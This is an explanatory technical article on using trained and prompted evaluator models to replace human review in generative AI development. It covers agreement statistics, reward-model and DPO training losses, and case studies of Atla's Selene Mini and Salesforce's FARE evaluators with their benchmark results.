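# Using trained evaluator models to replace human review in generative AI development

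## What evaluator models are and why developers want them

An evaluator model is an AI model that scores, compares or classifies the outputs of another AI model. Developers of generative AI use evaluators to make judgments that human reviewers used to make, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows a company's policy, or which of two drafts is better. Most evaluators are large language models, like the models they evaluate, and using them this way is often called "LLM-as-a-judge".

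So far, developers have used evaluators alongside human reviewers more often than they have replaced reviewers with them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It found that 74% of the agents in use depended mainly on human evaluation, with model judges as a complement. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a late 2025 survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, the rates of use were 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for model judges.

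### A support bot after a prompt change

Suppose a shop runs a support bot that uses the company's policy documents to answer questions about refunds. An engineer changes the bot's prompt, the written instructions that accompany every customer's question, by adding a line that tells it to be more helpful. Before the change goes live, somebody has to check whether the answers are still right.

Ordinary software tests, which feed in a fixed input and compare the output with the expected one, don't work well for language models because a model can word the same answer differently from one run to the next. "Your refund arrives within five working days" and "Expect the money in five business days" are both correct, but a test that accepts only the first wording would reject the second. Counting shared words leads to the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers, since "opened items qualify for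 a refund" and "opened items do not qualify for a refund" have nearly all their words in common.

Code can still check part of the job. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes an example test for a bot that handles a frustrated customer's refund. Code checks that the bot verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and was no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A model judges whether the bot showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up, because string comparison can't settle those questions.

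Skipping the check is a poor option because a prompt edit that looks harmless can make a model perform much worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models on sets of 30 cases, using five versions of the prompt. Firmer instructions about output format helped both models extract data. But when Commey added generic rules to the end of the user's prompt, one model went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9 on a task that required answering from supplied documents with citations. The 30 cases were expanded from a smaller hand-written set, so they cannot show how often this happens in real products.

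The remaining option is for someone to read the answers. With 200 test questions and a minute for each answer, reading the answers from one version of the prompt takes more than three hours. Five versions take two working days, and an engineer who could otherwise try all five in a morning will not wait that long.

### Where the scores go

The same need for a reader comes up throughout development, and what hangs on the score changes from stage to stage.

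A team first has to choose a model for its product. It puts the same questions to several candidates and uses the scores to pick one. It has to choose again whenever a better model comes out, and Anthropic says testing then takes weeks without an automatic test suite but days with one. Prompt work involves smaller, far more frequent decisions about whether to keep or undo an edit. AWS's guide *Evaluating quality and reliability in generated outputs* recommends using an evaluator here as a first filter, so that people read only the most promising results. A wrong score here wastes some effort, but later checks can still catch the problem.

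In training, the evaluator's score feeds directly into the calculation that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without anyone deciding on individual answers. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well, so a systematic bias in the evaluator can become a pattern in the model's answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward, so a model trained on those rewards has an incentive to ramble.

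The team sets a threshold for the evaluator's score in each category and does not release a version that falls short. AWS would approve minor releases based on these scores and use full or partial human evaluation for major ones.

After release, an evaluator can check each answer before a customer gets it, and its scores over time can show whether quality is slipping. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses at Netflix, where a model writes short messages telling viewers why they might like a title. Evaluators pass or fail each message on three essential criteria and give a reason. A failed message goes back to the writing model with the reason attached, for up to three more attempts, and the system drops it if it still fails. The team accepts the missed opportunity because a misleading message would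 damage viewers' trust. People rate about 300 new messages a week, and if the evaluators' verdicts drift from the human ratings, the team retunes the evaluators.

### Kinds of evaluator and forms of verdict

The quickest way to get an evaluator is to instruct a general-purpose language model to assess answers against stated criteria. This kind of evaluator, called a *prompted judge*, needs no special training, and a product manager can change the criteria by editing a paragraph. Netflix's evaluators are prompted judges, though the team systematically refines their instructions against human verdicts.

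A *trained evaluator* is a model whose weights developers have adjusted for evaluation. Training one takes labelled examples and effort, but the resulting model can be small. Eugene Yan notes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* that a small trained evaluator can respond in milliseconds, which a large prompted judge is unlikely to match. But according to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), evaluators trained on collections of preferences often struggle with unfamiliar tasks, even though they tend to do well on benchmarks.

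Some trained evaluators write a *critique* explaining their verdict. Atla, the company that built the Selene family of evaluators, suggests using the critique to regenerate failed answers in real time. This only works if the explanation is right. The Netflix team uses the evaluator's reason as the instruction for the next draft, so it counts a correct rejection with the wrong reason as an error.

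A *reward model* is a trained evaluator whose score serves to train another model. In the standard recipe that Lambert and colleagues set out, people look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developers then copy a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it so that the chosen answer gets the higher number. The link between the numbers and the human choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

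P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training lowers the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all the pairs. This value shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

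Verdicts also come in several forms. In a *pairwise comparison*, the evaluator picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. This suits matters of degree such as tone, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Rating each answer on its own, say from 1 to 10, avoids that growth. For many product decisions, a plain yes or no is more useful than either. A team deciding whether to send an answer about refunds needs to know if it is faithful to the policy, and a comparison with another answer doesn't establish that.

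A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that turns a vague demand into narrower ones. For a bot that answers from a knowledge base, Commey splits "accurate" into three requirements: the retrieved documents support every claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the bot declines to answer when the sources are not enough. Anthropic advises giving each criterion to a separate judge and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

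### From counting words to GPT-4

Automatic scoring of text is older than today's language models. BLEU, a metric from 2002, scores a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries but measures how much of the reference appears in the summary. Both are fast and cheap, but they penalise valid rephrasing. A later metric, BERTScore, compares learned numerical representations of words instead of matching the words themselves, so synonyms count as close. It still needs a reference answer, and open-ended questions often have no single correct answer.

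Reward models score an output without comparing it to a reference answer. From 2017, researchers trained them on human choices and used them to steer other models, first on narrow tasks such as summarising and then on chat assistants. Anthropic's work on "Constitutional AI" went further by having a language model, guided by written principles, choose the less harmful of two answers, and then training on those choices.

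*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made prompted judges respectable. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs. It agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

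A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having superhuman judgement. If each voter sides with the majority nine times in ten, independently of the others, two voters agree on 82% of the pairs, while a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with each voter on 90%. Zheng and colleagues interpret their own result similarly, as close alignment with the majority.

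The 85% also leaves out every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. That removes about a third of the votes, presumably including many of the hardest. When those votes are included and inconsistent verdicts count as ties, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time, and people agree with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. A developer comparing two versions of one prompt is usually judging closely matched outputs, where agreement is lower.

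MT-Bench measures whether an evaluator shares people's preferences, which is a different thing from being right. Two later test sets moved towards checkable answers:

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, contains just under 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They cover ordinary chat, trickier chat with deliberately misleading answers, safety, and reasoning. In many cases the rejected answer has a definite fault, such as a bug in the code.
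- JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, contains 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. One model wrote both answers in each pair, so differences of style give little away. The evaluator gets each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

When Tan and colleagues published JudgeBench in 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that in tests from spring 2026, the two best judges agreed with the correct label on more than 95% of the JudgeBench items they were scored on.

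### The case for automation and the main objection

Commey gives rough figures for evaluating 1,000 outputs, taken from the literature rather than his own measurements. Human evaluation costs $1,000 or more and takes days, while a model judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours. Experts such as doctors or lawyers are even scarcer than ordinary raters.

Coverage may matter more than cost. Netflix's system produces hundreds of thousands of distinct messages a week, and people rate only 300 of them, well under one per cent. Without an evaluator, most of the rest would reach viewers unchecked.

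*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

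The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring. But this is a coarse measure, and the firm was an unusually favourable setting because it had unlimited access to AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same shortage of reviewers across organisations, with AI-assisted code being produced faster than people can review it.

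Repeatability is a less obvious advantage. A team can run the same evaluator with the same rubric on last month's answers and today's, whereas a panel of human raters changes and gets tired. But an evaluator can also be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues found that two widely used judges were highly consistent from run to run but strongly tended to favour an answer because of its position.

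The main objection is that the evaluator is itself a language model, with the same kinds of failings as the model it checks, and nobody has verified its judgement on the task at hand. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with candidate answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It could solve at least one of those problems when asked separately, but the candidate answers had misled it. When it solved each problem first and then graded against its own solution, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

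Those errors came from a 2023 model, but newer work gives a more basic reason for doubt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the text of rubrics without the answers, and the classifiers could still partly predict the judges' scores. When the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion, which should have changed the verdict, the judges often gave the same verdict as before, so they were responding in part to how the question was worded.

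The only remedy is to compare the evaluator's judgments with people's, so automation shifts human work more than it eliminates it. Netflix's team started with about 900 labelled messages, then added 300 a week. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a coaching tool for dental hygienists, notes that a chosen judge can go out of date within months, so the comparison has to be repeated.

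### What 85% agreement can hide

The simplest way to make the comparison is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which evaluator and human give the same verdict. Take 100 answers from the support bot, each of which a person and an evaluator have marked pass or fail:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: pass | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Evaluator: fail | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

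They agree on 75 passes and 10 fails, so raw agreement is 85%. But most of the answers are good, and two raters who pass most answers will often agree even if neither has any skill. An evaluator that passed every answer without reading it would reach 80% agreement.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If the two raters kept their overall pass rates but gave out their verdicts at random, both would pass an answer 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the time and both would fail it 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters actually cover:

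kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the evaluator that passes everything. Yan cites a common convention that counts values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement.

Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench also has a kappa of about 0.48. The gap between the two figures probably has a different cause here. If two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so correcting for chance cannot explain the whole drop. Ties may explain the rest, since the 85% excludes them. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues report 66% agreement, against the 33% expected from random verdicts. The same kind of correction reduces that to about 0.49.

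Neither number shows whether an evaluator tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones. The evaluator in the table passed 10 of the 20 answers that the human failed, so it missed half of the bad ones. A different evaluator could catch 15 of the 20 and wrongly fail 10 good answers. Its raw agreement would also be 85%, but it would miss only a quarter of the bad answers. Real evaluators have also made one kind of error more often than the other. In an early test that Yan describes, GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4, recognised more than 95% of the summaries that were consistent with their source article but only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones.

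How much this matters depends on how developers use the score. When they use it to block bad answers in production, catching failures matters most, and Kong and colleagues give it three times the weight of passing good messages when they tune Netflix's evaluators. If the support bot sent 10,000 answers a day at the rates in the table, its evaluator would pass 1,000 that a human reviewer would have stopped.

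## How Selene Mini was trained as a general evaluator

Selene Mini is a trained evaluator that the London company Atla released in January 2025. Atla started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and trained it to assess other models' answers against whatever criteria the user supplies. *Atla Selene Mini* (Alexandru, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from raw data to finished model.

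Atla sold evaluators, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. A month after Selene Mini, the company launched a larger model, Selene 1, through an API, which lets customers' software use the model over the internet. *Frontier AI needs frontier evaluators. Meet Selene* (2025), published by Atla, advertised Selene 1 as "the best model on the market for evals". Atla added Selene Mini to the API in April 2025.

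The business was short-lived. In July 2025 Atla archived the software for connecting to the API and said the API was no longer active. The company turned to finding recurring failures in AI agents. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Atla, still listed it as active in April 2026 (*Atla*) but as inactive by the end of May (*Jobs at Atla*). The models remained available after the service closed because Atla had published their weights. Users downloaded them more than 60,000 times, and Atla's download page for Selene 1 was still up in July 2026. But customers who had relied on the API had to run the model on their own machines, or find another evaluator and check its judgments against people's.

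### Prometheus and FLAMe

Selene Mini had two well-known predecessors, now mainly of historical interest. Prompted judges had shown position bias and other faults, and from 2023 researchers tried to fix these by training models specifically to evaluate. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, count Prometheus (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024) among the early attempts, which learned from a teacher model's outputs and often handled only one or two kinds of evaluation. FLAMe (2024) learned from a much broader mixture of tasks, in the hope that it could then handle criteria it had never seen.

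Prometheus was soon outdated. In Alexandru and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-weight version of Prometheus 2 averages 0.520 across tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B, with no evaluator training, averages 0.660. FLAMe stayed more competitive, and its 24-billion-weight version beats Selene Mini by 0.811 to 0.778 on LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a source document supports a claim. For Selene Mini, Atla borrowed FLAMe's idea of a broad training mixture and took some of the data from the Prometheus project.

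### From a label to a pair of evaluations

The training data came from 16 public datasets with 577,000 examples in total. Atla used only datasets published after 2023, because the answers in older ones tend to come from weaker models. The examples are a mix of pairwise comparisons, ratings (such as 1 to 5) and classifications (such as "Yes" or "No"). Each example has a label, the verdict that the dataset treats as correct.

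In every format, Atla put the request, the answer or answers and the judging instructions into a single prompt. It also shuffled the two answers in each pairwise example so that the model could not learn to favour a position.

Such datasets contain verdicts but, as Xu and colleagues note, rarely include critiques that explain them. They also lack examples of bad evaluation for the model to learn to avoid, so Atla generated both the critiques and the bad examples.

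In one example given by Alexandru and colleagues, a novelist asks for a funny author's note to go with a comic mystery. The answer is a lifeless paragraph in which the author says they "had reasons for writing the book" and admits to not knowing how to make the note humorous. The rubric scores the use of humour from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and the dataset labels this answer 1. The example comes from the Feedback Collection, a dataset made for Prometheus, so the label probably came from a model rather than a person.

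Before generating anything, Atla cleaned the raw data by removing duplicates and examples with missing values. It also scored four of its largest datasets with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and discarded examples that fell below a threshold. To set the thresholds, Atla trained models on single datasets and compared the results, for example using 20,000 examples chosen at random and 20,000 chosen by ArmoRM. The filter helped some datasets a lot and others very little. Because ArmoRM's scores affected which examples Selene Mini was trained on, any bias in those scores could carry over.

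Atla then had to pair the right verdict on the author's note with a wrong one. For a yes/no or A/B label, the wrong verdict is the opposite. For a 1-to-5 rating, Atla picked a score at least two points from the label, in this case 3, presumably because a 2 in place of a 1 is hardly an error.

Next, a language model was instructed to argue for each score. Its critique for the score of 1 says the note lacks wit and anecdotes, and suggests adding funny experiences from the writing process. Its critique for the score of 3 praises the note for doing "a great job of incorporating humor" and suggests adding a little more. The note contains no humour, so the second critique is fluent but defends the wrong score.

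Sometimes the generated critique contradicted the verdict, as it would if it criticised the note for being humourless and then gave it a 3. This happened in 23.7% of the evaluations with wrong verdicts and 0.8% of those with right ones. The most likely reason is that the generating model had trouble defending plainly false verdicts. Atla used a prompted model to find the contradictions and removed them from the evaluations with right verdicts. Contradictions do less harm in the evaluations with wrong verdicts, because training steers the model away from those evaluations. But some of them presumably contain sound criticism, which the model then learns to avoid along with the bad verdict.

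After training, Selene Mini's critiques contradicted its verdicts in only about 0.1% of 3,000 evaluations. This consistency is useful, but a critique can match its verdict when both are wrong. Even the good critiques in the training data came from a model that was given the verdict in advance and wrote reasons to fit it, and the consistency check did not test whether those reasons were true.

Five of the people who built Selene Mini later worked on a way to test the critiques that model judges write. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collects such critiques of AI agents doing customer support and coding. People checked whether each critique had found the error in the right place and whether its reasoning was good. The dataset came out more than a year after Selene Mini, so it was not used to train the model.

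### The training loss

After these steps, each example consists of a prompt and two evaluations of the same material, and training has to make the model more likely to write the right one. Atla used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers usually apply DPO to chatbots, using pairs of answers to a user's question rather than pairs of evaluations.

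DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section without a separate reward model, because it derives each text's score from the language model's own probabilities. Write x′ for the prompt to the evaluator and y for an evaluation, which consists of a critique q and a judgment j. The score of the evaluation is

s(y) = β · log( π(y | x′) / π₀(y | x′) ).

Here π(y | x′) is the probability that the model in training writes y in reply to x′, and π₀(y | x′) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original Llama model. The constant β sets how much a change in probability affects the score. An evaluation has a positive score if training has made it more likely and a negative score if less likely.

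With y_c for the chosen evaluation (the one with the right verdict) and y_r for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a single example has the same form as a reward model's:

L_DPO = log(1 + exp(s(y_r) − s(y_c))).

Atla added a second term:

L = L_DPO + α · L_NLL, where L_NLL = −log π(y_c | x′).

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and some versions divide it by the length of the text. The number α sets the weight of this term relative to the first. Atla tried 0.5 and 1 and chose 1.

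The loss includes the second term, a likelihood term, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. At the start of training both scores are 0, and the DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the chosen evaluation e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely and the rejected one e⁴⁰ times less likely. The scores are then −1 and −4, and the DPO loss falls to 0.05, even though the model is now far less likely to write the chosen evaluation than before training. The probability has moved to other outputs. The likelihood term counters this by rising whenever the chosen evaluation becomes less probable. It covers only chosen evaluations, since training should not make the rejected ones more likely.

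The likelihood term alone would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. It would not use the wrong evaluations that Atla had generated.

Atla left the critiques out of 30% of the training pairs and kept only the two verdicts, a proportion it took from earlier work at Salesforce. Xu and colleagues explain that such examples isolate the training signal for the judgment. In the author's-note example, the good critique is about 90 words long and the verdict is a single digit. Much of the difference between the two evaluations is therefore wording, so the model can reduce its loss by learning how the better critiques tend to be worded, whereas pairs without critiques leave it only the verdicts to learn from.

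Training took 16 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, in a single pass over the data. That is a small training run for a language model, and most of the training method concerns the data.

### Results on Atla's benchmarks

Alexandru and colleagues tested Selene Mini on 11 benchmarks that had not supplied its training data. Three use ratings, six use pairs and two use classification. The overall figure is the mean of the averages for the three types:

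| | Selene Mini | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (correlation) | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.468 |
| Pairwise (accuracy) | 0.775 | 0.747 | 0.688 |
| Classification (accuracy) | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.825 |
| Mean of the three | 0.756 | 0.743 | 0.660 |

The trained model clearly outperformed the base model, most of all at rating. This matters commercially because Atla found in more than 100 interviews that users prefer ratings, while pairwise comparisons are rare in industry.

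The rating figures are Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the reference scores. An evaluator that marked every answer one point too high would still have a perfect correlation of 1. A team using that evaluator to block answers scoring below 3 would let bad answers through, so it needs to know more than the correlation.

Selene Mini's lead over GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model that many developers used as a prompted judge, is much smaller. Selene Mini wins on six of the 11 benchmarks and loses on five. Much of its lead comes from RewardBench, where it scores 0.891 against 0.801, and EvalBiasBench, a test of resistance to known biases, where it scores 0.863 against 0.725. Without those two benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini would lead by about 0.001. Larger models did better overall without evaluator training: GPT-4o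 averages 0.779 and Llama 3.3 70B averages 0.782.

The RewardBench score is still impressive for a model this small, since it is higher than GPT-4o's 0.846, but Selene Mini chose the wrong answer in about one pair out of nine. After training, accuracy on LFQA, which compares long answers to questions, fell from the base model's 0.730 to 0.688.

LLM-AggreFact is the benchmark that most closely matches the support bot in the previous section, because the bot's answers have to be faithful to the refund policy. Selene Mini's accuracy on it is 0.778, so more than a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Its accuracy is about two points higher than the untrained model's and level with GPT-4o-mini's.

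Atla also ran Judge Arena, a public website where visitors compared two evaluators' verdicts and voted for the better one. An early version of Selene Mini ranked first there in January 2025, ahead of 25 other evaluators, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Atla called this result preliminary.

### Agreement with doctors and financial experts

Benchmark prompts are tidier than the ones customers write, so Alexandru and colleagues also compared Selene Mini's judgments with expert labels on tasks from two industries. The model had no examples from either task to learn from.

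CRAFT-MD consists of conversations between a model playing a doctor and a model playing a patient. Medical experts had labelled each conversation on three questions, and Selene Mini matched their labels more often than the base model did:

| | Selene Mini | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient use medical terminology? | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Does the conversation cover the relevant medical history? | 0.68 | 0.62 |
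| Does it allow a conclusion about the most likely diagnosis? | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The evaluator does best at spotting technical words, which mostly takes reading and requires less medical knowledge than the other questions. It disagrees with the experts 38% of the time on the diagnosis question, which presumably matters more to a hospital.

FinanceBench contains questions about listed companies, with answers and supporting extracts from financial documents. The evaluator has to tell sound answers from ones with invented content. Selene Mini's accuracy is 0.717, compared with 0.664 for the base model. The test set has roughly equal numbers of good and bad answers, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and Cohen's kappa is about 0.43, which only just counts as moderate agreement.

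Selene Mini's gains on these two datasets were ten points and five, which Atla describes as dramatic in its summary, but about 26 of every 100 verdicts on CRAFT-MD and 28 on FinanceBench still contradict the experts. The comparison also doesn't show whether a team should choose Selene Mini over another evaluator, because it tests Selene Mini only against the model it was built from. A fairer test would include a larger prompted judge, as well as a second human expert to show how often experts disagree with each other.

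### The JudgeBench result

Later in 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce published results for Selene's 8-billion-weight version on JudgeBench, the set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. It chose the correct answer whichever order the two were shown in on 74 pairs, a consistent accuracy of 21.14%. Random guessing would average 25%.

Selene's below-baseline score gives no evidence that it could do the task, but it also doesn't show that Selene is worse than a coin flip at recognising correct answers. Position bias alone can push a score below the 25% baseline. An evaluator that always picked the first answer would score zero, because its verdict would change whenever the answers were swapped. Luck may also have contributed, since pure guessing on 350 pairs would produce a score this low about one time in 20.

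Selene Mini gets 89% on RewardBench but 21% here, and only a small part of the gap comes from the stricter scoring, which requires the evaluator to be right in both orders. Even if an evaluator that is wrong on 10.9% of verdicts never got the same pair wrong in both orders, it would lose at most 21.8% of the pairs. Stricter scoring could therefore bring 89% down to 78% at the lowest. Xu and colleagues also tested Selene on PPE Correctness, another pairwise benchmark, which does not require the evaluator to be right in both orders. It scored 53.3%, barely above chance.

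JudgeBench's items probably explain most of the gap. Their style gives little indication of which response is better, so the evaluator has to work out which chain of reasoning is sound. If Selene's training data resembled the 1.4 million existing examples that Xu and colleagues gathered for their own evaluator, Selene had little practice at this. The pairwise examples in that collection dealt largely with chat and much less with reasoning, and the collection lacked questions from newer, harder datasets.

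Selene Mini's small size does not fully explain its weak result on JudgeBench. In the same comparison, three other evaluators with 8 billion weights scored between 30% and 56%, and Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model, scored 52% without evaluator training.

The test comes from a competitor, Salesforce, which was presenting its own newer evaluator family, FARE. Salesforce had built FARE for reasoning and chose benchmarks that suit that purpose. These are good reasons to doubt that the comparison shows Selene at its best, but a faulty set-up looks unlikely. On When2Call, a test of judgments about when an AI should use a tool, Selene scored 56% under the same both-orders rule. Among evaluators of similar size with a When2Call score, only FARE did better, and a broken prompt would probably have lowered Selene's score there too. The two teams were also on good terms, and Atla's report thanks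 Xu by name for helpful discussions.

Atla's average of 0.756 and the 21% are compatible because they measure different abilities. The 11 benchmarks mostly test whether an evaluator agrees with people's preferences, follows a rubric or checks a claim against a document. JudgeBench already existed when Selene Mini came out, but it was not among the 11. If it had been included as one of seven pairwise benchmarks, a score of 0.21 would have lowered the overall average only from 0.756 to about 0.73. A reader who saw only that average could not have told that the evaluator was guessing on one kind of task. This could matter within a single support bot conversation, because judging whether a reply sounds patient is close to what Selene Mini was trained to do, while checking whether the bot correctly calculated a partial refund on a discounted order is closer to what JudgeBench tests.

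## How FARE was built and used to train other models

FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators) is a pair of trained evaluators that Salesforce released in October 2025. FARE-8B has 8 billion weights and is based on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. FARE-20B is based on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI that has about 20 billion weights but uses only 3.6 billion of them at a time, which makes it fast for its size.

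Salesforce built FARE to work out which of two answers is correct in maths, code, logic and the use of software tools. Atla's Selene Mini, which was built to apply whatever criteria a customer supplied, did badly at this harder task. Salesforce also tested FARE in the development of other models, using it to pick the best of several answers or to supply the reward in training.

### The training examples

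Xu and colleagues trained FARE on 2.5 million examples of five tasks. Two of them, pairwise comparison and rating, were also part of Selene Mini's training. The other three are about correctness:

- *Step-level evaluation*: find the mistake in a solution that is divided into numbered steps, or report that there is none.
- *Reference-based verification*: decide whether an answer agrees with a known correct answer.
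- *Reference-free verification*: decide whether an answer is correct without seeing the correct one.

About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets labeled by people or strong language models. The team wrote a rubric by hand for each dataset, following the original annotators' instructions where these existed. Some of the data was not originally made for evaluation. SWE-Rank, for instance, was made to train search tools to match a software problem with the code that causes it. Salesforce turned it into yes/no questions about whether a given function needs editing to fix the problem.

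The existing data had few verification examples and few hard reasoning questions, so Salesforce made another 1.1 million examples. One method was to add errors to correct examples. Suppose the support bot issues refunds by sending an order number and an amount to a payment tool. A program can spoil a correct request by writing the amount as a word, leaving out the order number, adding a field that the tool doesn't accept, or dropping a bracket. Nobody has to label the result, because the program put the error there. But this method trains the evaluator only on the kinds of error that someone thought to list.

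The other method starts from questions with known answers, such as competition maths problems. Salesforce collected up to 20 answers to each question from a pool of 12 weak and strong language models, and marked each one against the known answer. Every marked answer can serve as a verification example, and a right and a wrong answer to the same question make a pair. The marking checks only the final result, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step can still count as correct.

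### Sampling four verdicts and keeping a correct one

These examples have correct verdicts but usually no critiques. Atla filled the same gap by having a language model write a critique for each verdict. Salesforce had the evaluator write its own critiques and trained it on some of those that led to the right verdict. This is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, and it works as follows:

1. Take a batch of unused examples. The current evaluator writes four evaluations of each one, with enough randomness that they differ.
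2. Compare the four verdicts with the label. Keep one of the correct evaluations, chosen at random, and drop the example if all four are wrong.
3. Fine-tune the evaluator on the evaluations that remain.
4. Repeat with the next batch, starting from the updated evaluator.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the likelihood term of Atla's loss. FARE-8B trained on 50,000 examples per batch and FARE-20B on 250,000, so one pass over the data takes 50 rounds for FARE-8B and ten for FARE-20B.

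Making four attempts at each example lets the evaluator learn from examples it usually gets wrong. If each attempt has probability p of reaching the right verdict, the example is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is 59% at p = 0.2. But the filter checks only the verdict, so a critique used for training may be nonsense that reached the right verdict by luck. When an evaluator guesses between two answers, p is 0.5 and the example is kept 94% of the time. Lucky guesses are less common in step-level evaluation, where a ten-step solution allows 11 different verdicts.

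Within each batch, training began with the examples the evaluator had got right all four times and ended with those it had got right once. This ordering raised FARE-8B's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps in maths solutions, from 53.4 to 58.0. It made almost no difference to pairwise comparison.

Xu and colleagues chose rejection sampling partly to avoid imitating a stronger teacher model, which trains an evaluator on text it would not have written itself and makes the result depend heavily on the choice of teacher. In Salesforce's loop, the evaluator learns only from its own output, so training makes its better evaluations more frequent. Full reinforcement learning also trains the evaluator on its own output, but Xu and colleagues considered it too slow and too fragile for millions of examples, and earlier evaluators trained that way had mostly used a small amount of data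 for a single task. Rejection sampling generates evaluations in bulk and then runs a standard fine-tuning job. Its drawback is that it discards the wrong evaluations, whereas Atla's method and reinforcement learning both use them to make the model less likely to produce similar ones.

Salesforce expected the finished version of Qwen3-8B to be hard to fine-tune further, so it built FARE-8B from the base model instead. It first trained the base model on evaluations by a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

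The training also reduced position bias. On five pairwise benchmarks, gpt-oss-20B gave the same verdict in both orders 78% of the time on average, compared with 83% for FARE-20B.

### Picking the best of ten answers

A model that fails a maths problem at the first attempt may solve it if it tries ten times, but something then has to pick out the right attempt. Developers call this *reranking*. Xu and colleagues tested it on JETTS, a benchmark that supplies ten answers to each question from several models. Some of the results, as the percentage of questions answered correctly:

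| Model that wrote the answers | Questions | Single answer | FARE-20B's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 24.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH | 63.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
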